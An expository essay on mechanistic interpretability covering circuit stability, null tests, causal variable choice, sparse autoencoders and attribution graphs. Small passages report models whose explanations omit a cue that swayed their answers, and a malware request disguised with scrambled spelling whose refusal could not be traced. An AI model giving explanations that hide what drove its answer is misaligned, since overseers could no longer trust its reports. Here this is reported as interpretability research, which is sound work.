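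### How much circuits vary

Even with the task fixed, a circuit can depend on which prompts are in the sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026, first released in 2025) measured this dependence by treating a circuit as an estimate from data, like an average in an opinion poll, and repeating the estimation under controlled changes. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. They found circuits using fast approximations to patching that score every connection between components.

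They measured the similarity of two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no connections in common to 1 for identical circuits. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections.

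| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The bootstrap resampling created 100 new datasets, each drawn at random from the original with repetition allowed. The paraphrasing experiment left out subject–verb agreement because that task's prompts are very simple, so the rows do not cover quite the same tasks. Scores also varied widely around the averages. Under the bootstrap, GPT-2 small yielded the same circuit every time for subject–verb agreement but scored 0.67 for IOI, and the Llama models scored as low as 0.33.

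Some of this variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly for GPT-2 small, the effect of a connection typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its mean. The approximation increased the variation, often to more than the mean.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On the date task, one analysis of a Llama model summed scores across prompts and used average replacement values. Another took the median score and used values from corrupted prompts. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. The overlap score slightly exaggerates the conflict, because circuits of such different sizes could not have scored above 0.36. On IOI, the same model's circuits had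 at most 12 connections and disagreed with it on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability is little evidence about the stability of more accurate circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap under resampling and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit would fall below that minimum. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the same problem with a discovery procedure that has stability guarantees.

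However, circuits that look different may perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task of copying a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed with token frequency, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect a difference, since they found one in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. Low overlap between circuits is therefore a reason to doubt that any one list of connections is the only correct one, but it does not show that the model computes its answer in several ways.

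Faithfulness scores also depend on the comparison. Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that the scores change with the method of ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that they also change with which connections the researcher keeps. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, rather than only the connections in the circuit, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

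### Null tests for a particular variable

A large effect may have nothing to do with the variable a researcher has in mind. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and make-up. But ablating another task's circuit lowered it almost as much, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points for circuits from one discovery method and 5.4 for those from another. Most of the circuits were therefore hardly specific to their task, even though they mattered more than random components.

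Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turned this kind of check into a general rule. Every positive result should come with a null test that resembles the original experiment as closely as possible but leaves out the identity of the variable. The evidence is the excess over the null:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta$ is the measured effect, $I_C$ the intervention on the variable and $I_0$ the matched null.

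Eftekharizadeh applied the rule to models explaining their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came after a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the explanations rarely mentioned it. In one experiment, he tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue anyway. He copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194 on his scale. Activations from a run in which the cue named a different option moved them by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue named.

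In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the activations that predicted very accurately which option the cue had named, then erased the activations' component along it. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this had a small but measurable effect, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. Erasing random directions with similar geometry had less effect, so the result would have passed a common test. But it failed his stricter one, because erasing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, and he had required this control to reproduce clearly less than half.

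The scrambled direction is a demanding control because Eftekharizadeh fitted it to the same differences between runs with different cues. It lacks the correct option labels but may still contain other information about the cue. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence against a claim about *which* option the cue named than against any influence of the cue. He concludes only that use of the cue is "not established".

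A fourth model did pass, in an experiment that replaced the activations' component along the direction instead of erasing it. But those replacements changed the activations roughly three times as much as the scrambled control did and twelve times as much as the random one, so their larger effect may be due just to the size of the change.

### Is relevance subjective?

Hesslow argued that our interests determine only which comparison we make, so relevance is not a matter of the researcher's taste. Van Fraassen likewise held that context selects among factors that are already objectively relevant. Salmon and the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict the relation $R$. If $R$ can be anything, any truth can explain any other.

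For networks, we can restrict $R$ to the effect of a stated intervention on a stated measure over stated prompts. The effects of 3, 0.2 and 4 in the worked example are then all correct, and anyone with the weights and the prompts can check them. They seem to conflict only if someone leaves out the comparison and reports that the activation "matters" or "doesn't matter".

*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the idea that context determines whether a sentence like "this explains that" is true. The reply to the charge of subjectivity doesn't need that idea, because a researcher can state the comparison in the claim itself instead of leaving it to context.

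This seems to answer the charge, but a clearly stated comparison can still be a poor one. For example, the effect of setting $g$ to zero is objective, but few people want to know it. A researcher can also try ten comparisons and truthfully report the one that gave an impressive result, which is why Eftekharizadeh fixed his thresholds before looking at the test data. A claim about the circuit for a whole task also covers prompts outside the sample, so it can be wrong even when the comparison is clear and every measurement is exact. This is ordinary sampling error, which researchers can estimate by resampling.

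## Choosing the variables that can count as causes

Once an experimenter has stated a comparison, she knows what value to put in place of an activation, but she still has to decide whether to replace that activation or some combination of several. An intervention sets a variable, so she has to choose the variables first, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about what caused an outcome in the same system. Suppose a train reaches a junction where both tracks lead to the station, and it takes the right-hand one. If our only variable is the position of the switch, the switch did not cause the train's arrival, because the train would have arrived with the switch in either position. If we have a separate variable for each track, we can keep the left-hand track empty and take the train off the right-hand one. The train then does not arrive, so its being on the right-hand track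 was a cause of its arrival.

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that some variables are better than others for causal analysis and gives criteria for choosing them. A variable's values should be mutually exclusive, and each variable should be settable independently of the others, so a model should not include both height in inches and height in feet. Setting a variable should have a definite effect. Relations between variables should be stable, holding under many background conditions, and sparse, with each variable depending on few others. Woodward also prefers variables that people can measure and manipulate. He argues that once the goal is causal explanation, which variables serve that goal depends on the system itself.

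### Total cholesterol

A familiar scientific variable can fail the requirement that a cause have a definite effect. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who measure total cholesterol without knowing that it has two parts: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
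| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Setting the total to medium has no single effect on the risk, because one diet would make the risk 0.1 and another 0.8. Among people whose total is already medium, the risk is about 0.61, because most of them have the dangerous combination. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would produce a single number that depended on which diet the doctors happened to use.

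Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that only the total matters, with a risk of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total. Setting the total to medium now gives a risk of 0.3 however we do it. But HDL also causes a second disease, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of setting the total on that disease is still ambiguous. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong concludes that an intervention is well defined only with respect to a particular effect. We should therefore ask whether a variable suits a particular study rather than whether it is a cause in general.

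### Red, scarlet or cyan

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that causes should be proportional to their effects, with just enough detail to bring them about. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and only red things pecks at a scarlet paint chip. "The chip was red" seems a better explanation than "the chip was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. In Woodward's version of the principle, changes in the cause should correspond to changes in the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this condition, but one with a separate value for every shade does not, since a change from scarlet to crimson makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks. In the score-and-label network, "$a$ was above 0.2" is likewise more proportional to the positive label than "$a$ was 1".

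Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the principle cannot pick out the right level of detail. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan lines up with pecking as neatly as red versus not red, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. We could exclude this variable by requiring the values to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck or not peck, but that requirement would favor some explanations that are plainly worse. If the pigeon would also peck when someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, then "red or food or tickling or stimulation" would cover more of the possibilities than "red" does, and so would count as the better explanation.

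Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability doesn't rule out the long disjunction. As it stands, the disjunction is less stable than "red", because colour works only in the light, food has its own conditions, and the disjunction needs all of these conditions at once. But we can write each set of conditions into the variable. The result is proportional, exhaustive and completely stable, yet citing it as the cause amounts to saying that the pigeon pecked because it was in one of the circumstances in which it pecks.

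Both difficulties arise in networks. A single patch, like a scarlet-and-cyan experiment, compares one actual value with one replacement, so it cannot show which coarser description of the activation matters. At the other extreme, the claim that the model answered "Mary" because its final activations were of a kind that produces "Mary" meets all three standards but explains nothing.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Franklin-Hall misreads the demand for exhaustiveness. An explanation should fully describe how the outcome depends on the factors it cites, and "red" does this for colour. Interventionists explain an event in order to identify changes that would have prevented it. Someone who learns only that the pigeon saw red, or ate, or felt a tickle does not know which of these to remove to prevent the outcome.

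*The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* answers the scarlet-and-cyan case by making exhaustiveness depend on context. Near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, those two values cover all the relevant possibilities. Elsewhere they leave out beige and olive green, so the variable is not acceptable. McDonald also assumes that each variable represents one type of property of one thing, such as the colour of the chip, so tickling can't be a value of the colour variable.

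These replies seem right about the pigeon, but they assume that colour is one factor and food another. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a restricted list of proper features, perhaps the metaphysically "natural" ones or the ones people can control. Ordinary language gives us such a list for pigeons and paint chips, but not for the inside of a network. Control does not narrow the choice there either, because an experimenter can set any combination of activations.

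### Two neurons

Suppose a network computes two quantities, $s$ and $t$, from its input and mixes them in two neurons:

$$n_1 = s + t, \qquad n_2 = s - t, \qquad \text{output} = n_1 + n_2 = 2s$$

The two contributions of $t$ cancel, so changing $t$ never changes the output while the network runs normally. Ablation here means setting a neuron to zero.

| Input | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output | Output with $n_1$ ablated | Output with $n_2$ ablated |
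|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1,\ t=1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $s=1,\ t=-1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On the first input only $n_1$ appears to matter, and on the second only $n_2$ does. The inputs differ only in $t$, so $t$ determines which neuron looks relevant even though $t$ has no effect on the output.

Patching from the second input into the first gives odder results. Replacing $n_1$ alone lowers the output from 2 to 0, and replacing $n_2$ alone raises it to 4, but replacing both leaves it at 2. A researcher who patched one neuron at a time would find two large, opposite effects, even though both inputs produce the same output.

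All of these measurements are correct. We can recover the original quantities from the neurons as $s = (n_1+n_2)/2$ and $t = (n_1-n_2)/2$. Setting $n_1$ to zero on the first input changes both $s$ and $t$ from 1 to 0, and the output falls because $s$ has changed. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, uses a person's height and weight to show that an intervention on one variable in one description can change two variables in another. We could replace height and weight with their sum and difference and lose no information. But changing the sum or the difference alone changes both height and weight, and changing height or weight alone changes both the sum and the difference.

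Variables can count as causes even if they don't occupy separate places the way two neurons do. Spirtes considers a preference for separately located variables, using the positions of two particles as the example, but argues that many causes studied in biology and psychology do not occupy separate places and that real interventions need not act on one "real" property at a time. A drug might well change total cholesterol while leaving the difference between the two kinds the same. Separateness matters even less in a network, because a researcher can change $s$ alone by adjusting both neurons together.

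By Woodward's criteria, $s$ and $t$ are better variables than the neurons for explaining this output, because it depends on only one of $s$ and $t$. The neurons might be better for explaining a different effect. For example, if a later neuron received input from $n_1$ but not $n_2$, its activation would depend on both $s$ and $t$, but on $n_1$ and not on $n_2$.

### Causes relative to a set of variables

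Whether $t$ affects the output depends on which variables the model includes. If we hold $n_2$ fixed and raise $t$ by 1, $n_1$ rises by 1 and so does the output. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward counted $X$ as a contributing cause of $Y$ if, roughly, some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while we hold the variables off the path between them fixed at some values. By this definition, $t$ is a cause of the output in a model that includes the neurons, but not in one with only $s$, $t$ and the output.

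Strevens complained in a review of the book that this makes causation relative to how we represent a system. In 2008 Woodward conceded that being a *direct* cause is relative to a set of variables, since adding an intermediate variable can make a direct cause indirect. But he held that a variable is a cause without qualification if it meets the definition in at least one set, known or unknown, which makes $t$ a cause of the output.

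This answer leaves out what an experimenter most needs to know. The theory is meant to connect causes with what we could change, and nobody can change this output through $t$ without first holding a neuron fixed. Changing $t$ alone does nothing, but changing it with $n_2$ fixed changes the output. It seems better to accept that causes are relative to the variables in the model, and to say which variables those are.

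### More features than neurons

In a real network, the researcher does not start out knowing about $s$ and $t$. Researchers at first hoped that individual neurons and attention heads would serve as units, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). The network's design determines these units, so everyone agrees on them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Heads can also carry more than one kind of information, as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do.

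A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. For example, three features can share two activations if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

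The first activation responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. If only $A$ is present, the activations point exactly along $A$, and measuring them along that direction gives 1. If $B$ is present too, the same measurement gives only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when few features are present at once.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state the general form of the idea:

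$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of activations for a text $x$, each $a_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the text. A headline about a Wimbledon final may involve tennis, England and two players, while almost all other features have strength zero. The number of features, $M$, can be far larger than the number of dimensions. If the directions are random and there is a fixed limit on how many features are present at once, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

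If networks work this way, directions are better candidates for causes than neurons. But even a plane contains infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose among them.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most popular way to choose is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two steps. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activations:

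$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths from going below zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $S(f)$ is a penalty for using many features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse approximation. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is active and give it a name such as "chemical elements". They can also intervene by changing the feature's strength.

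This training goal does not depend on what the first network does with its activations. In the two-neuron network, suppose $s$ and $t$ are both zero on most inputs, and on the rest $s$ is 1 and $t$ is either 1 or −1. When $s$ is 1, the neurons' activations are $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$. A dictionary containing $n_1$ and $n_2$ describes each case with one active feature, while a dictionary containing $s$ and $t$ needs two. Sparsity therefore favours the neurons, although the output depends only on $s$. If $s$ and $t$ usually occurred one at a time, sparsity would favour the dictionary containing them.

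### Splitting and merging

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity on dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and on two dictionaries for a newer model.

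To test whether the smaller dictionary was complete, the researchers moved features into it from a larger one. Some improved the approximation, so the smaller dictionary must have been missing something. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing close to it. Other features made the approximation worse unless the researchers removed similar ones already there. These were often finer versions of existing features, a pattern known as feature splitting. Earlier work had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split in a larger dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

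Feature splitting raises the pigeon problem again. If a model's output depends only on whether a passage is in base64, the broad feature is proportional to the output, and the three narrow ones are too specific, like the shades of red in the pigeon example. A researcher who has only the larger dictionary may conclude that the "digits in base64" feature caused the output.

Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to represent them, but a blue square activates two at once. In a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Removing the "blue square" feature then removes both the colour and the shape, even if the output depends only on the colour.

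Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. This second autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions. Many features in large dictionaries therefore seem to be partly composite, and so not atomic, but this decomposition does not identify the atoms.

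### Persistence across runs and sizes

Uniqueness is easier to test, because one can train the same autoencoder again from a different random starting point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this 96 times for one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each time. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a match this close is unlikely to be chance. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

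The unstable features also had less effect on the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, and removing the stable ones still changed the predictions much more. The unstable features in different runs occupied roughly the same subspace, so the runs seem to have produced different axes for the same region, related as $n_1, n_2$ are to $s, t$. But this region was large, with an effective dimension around 60% of that of the whole space, so finding it again leaves a great deal undetermined.

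The figure of 75% depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses both a loose count, which compares only decoder directions, and a strict one, which also requires the encoder weights to match. The strict count is better suited to causal claims, because two features with the same decoder direction but different encoders can be active on different texts, and would then be different variables.

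Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about natural units. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of features, and the inputs combine those features in enough different ways, the dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that reproduced the activations exactly would sometimes need at least twice as many features at once. They also show that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones, provided it allows a suitable number to be active at once. So a feature in a small dictionary should often appear in larger ones too.

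They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different texts still shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Some broad features, such as one for words beginning with "a", got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, which suggests that splitting often results from forcing the description to be too sparse. This may explain part of what Leask and colleagues saw, since their GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold while the number of active features stayed around 40. But embedding models do not write text, so these tests do not show whether the features inside a language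 model persist in the same way.

Even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the causal question open. Peng and colleagues point out that when a narrow feature $c$, such as "potatoes", is active only if a broad one $p$, such as "food", is active too, the same activations have more than one description:

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

For any $\lambda$ of zero or more, each feature is active on the same texts under both descriptions. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as equivalent, but they differ under ablation. Suppose both strengths are 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Removing "potatoes" leaves "food" at a strength of 1 under the first description and 1.5 under the second. If the output depends on how strongly food is represented, ablating "potatoes" will have a different effect under each description.

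## Causes missing from the candidate set

An analysis can find causes only among the factors it is able to consider, which make up its candidate set. A factor that matters to an output can be missing from this set for four reasons:

- The tool has no feature that expresses it.
- The method holds it fixed.
- It has the same value on every prompt the researchers test.
- It belongs to an algorithm that nobody has thought of, so nobody looks for it.

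The resulting explanation need not look incomplete. It can predict every result in the data and still leave out something the network depends on.

### Output equals u times v

Suppose a network's last step multiplies two activations, $u$ and $v$, and $v$ is 1 on every prompt a researcher tests.

| Prompt | $u$ | $v$ | Output $= u \times v$ | Prediction if "the output is $u$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
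| Test 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Test 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Test 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| New | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Patching $u$ from one test prompt into another changes the output to its value on the first prompt. Patching $v$, or replacing it with its average, doesn't change the output. The researcher concludes that the output equals $u$, and her explanation is correct until she reaches a prompt where $v$ is 0.

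Her measurements are correct, and $v$ is irrelevant under the comparisons she made. She would be wrong only if she took the result to describe what the network does on all prompts.

Setting $v$ to zero would have revealed that the output depends on it, because the output then falls to 0 on every prompt. But she would have to think of ablating $v$, and zero ablation also picks out every other constant the network relies on. A sparse autoencoder can also miss $v$. Its decoder adds the same constant vector to every approximation, and that vector can supply $v$'s value of 1, so the dictionary can reproduce $v$ perfectly without having a feature for it.

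Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, contains a real factor of this kind. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe "can't answer" features that stay active unless features for a familiar name or an answerable question suppress them. These features are inactive on questions about celebrities, so a study that used only such questions would miss their role in the answers. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unfamiliar "Michael Batkin". This works when someone can guess which prompts to pair. But the researchers' tool has tens of millions of features, nearly all inactive on any given prompt, and they had no general way to tell which inactive ones mattered.

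### What a dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is the difference $e = x - \hat{x}$ between the activations and their approximation. Researchers often report the squared length of $e$ as a fraction of the variation in $x$. Even when this fraction is small, the error can contain information that the network's output depends on. Suppose the activations are $(3, 1)$ and the dictionary has a single feature, which captures the first number exactly. The error is $(0, 1)$, and its squared length is a tenth of the activations' squared length. But if the next layer reads only the second number, the output depends entirely on the 10% that the dictionary misses.

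Some of the error consists of features that a better dictionary would contain, and some comes from the autoencoder itself. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the two by fitting a linear map that predicts the error from the original activations. The hypothesis is that the predictable part consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, together with dense components that a sparse dictionary describes poorly. The unpredictable part should be mostly error that the autoencoder introduces, for instance by assigning the wrong strength to a feature it has learned. An unlearned feature is a candidate cause that the analysis has left out, while a wrong strength is a measurement error. However, the unpredictable share is only an upper limit on the error the autoencoder introduces.

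*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some support to this account. In Gemma-2-9b, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose dictionaries, and less of that error was linearly predictable. The general-purpose dictionaries had left out structure that features could have expressed. Specialising a dictionary recovers some missing candidates, but the dictionary then covers only one kind of text.

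Ameisen and colleagues measured the error of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%.

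To see the effect on behaviour, they replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's approximations. Although the approximation error was only about a ninth, the altered model's most probable next token differed from the original's on half the prompts. This was partly because errors in early layers distort the input to later ones. The test was also fairly hard, because they used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

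### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues built their transcoders in order to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model continues with "Austin". The procedure is:

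1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the prompt through the original model, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add each error back as a constant.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, meaning the proportions with which each head attends to each token, at their values from this run. Freeze the rescaling factors too. The result is a "local replacement model", which gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
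4. Draw an arrow from each active feature, input token and error to every later feature and output it affects directly.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.
6. Label the features by hand, group similar ones, and test the story by changing those features in the original model.

Freezing makes the arrows easy to compute, because the total input to a feature $t$ is now a plain sum over the nodes $s$ before it:

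$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 5 from "Dallas" features, 2 from features for the word "state" and 3 from an error. Its total input is 10, and the features account for 70% of it.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A shortcut also runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. The interventions also showed that the features were not the whole mechanism, because setting them to zero was often not enough to change an answer. In those cases, the researchers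 had to push them to a negative multiple of their normal strength.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cases describe only a small part of what the model does.

### Where the trail stops

Errors appear in the graph as separate nodes. Arrows lead out of an error node but not into it, so a researcher who traces an output back to one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues found an extreme case when they disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals and gave it to Haiku. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

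Missing features also make negative results hard to interpret. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" are sometimes active before the second line begins, and changing them changes the line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. For similar reasons, the researchers think failing to find a dangerous mechanism with this method would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

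Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and input tokens, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, the completeness score is 0.8 regardless of path length, but the replacement score falls with each step, to $0.8^2 = 0.64$ after two and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ after four.

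In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Ordinary transcoders tend to produce longer chains, where errors can enter at more points.

Pruning also removes candidates, but this loss is measurable because the scores can include pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and the default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

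Using the MLPs' own neurons in place of learned features would avoid the approximation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) confirms that graphs built from all the neurons have a replacement score of 1. When the comparison allowed only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders beat the neurons and another did not. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to account for subject–verb agreement almost completely. These results weaken the case for accepting reconstruction error to get a readable explanation. But a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so a candidate set that includes the neuron may still lack the particular thing that matters.

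### Attention held fixed

Freezing the attention patterns hides causes that the error nodes do not reveal. At position $q$, an attention head outputs a weighted sum over positions $k$:

$$\text{output}_q = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, M x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the residual stream at position $k$, $M$ is the head's fixed transformation and $\alpha_{qk}$ is the proportion of attention on $k$. This is a product, like $u \times v$, with $\alpha$ in the place of $v$. Once a researcher freezes $\alpha$, it becomes part of the connection's weight, and the graph has no node that could explain its value.

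Ameisen and colleagues show the consequence with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, arrows run from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This is accurate but doesn't explain why the model copied "Sally" and not some other word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but left out how the model picked that option.

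The researchers also kept attention frozen during the follow-up interventions, so those tests could not reveal that the explanation needed to include attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of the gap a few months later. Before a head converts its attention scores into proportions, each score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, the one attending and the one it might attend to. If we write each stream as a sum of features, we can multiply out the product:

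$$\text{score}_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\; d_i^{\top} W d_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $W$ is the head's matching matrix, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(q)$ is that feature's strength at position $q$. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads first move the information "the last word was Aunt" onto the token "Sally". At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" for those heads alone, the model predicted typical aunts' names instead of "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature. They could not fully trace the feature's source because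 error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

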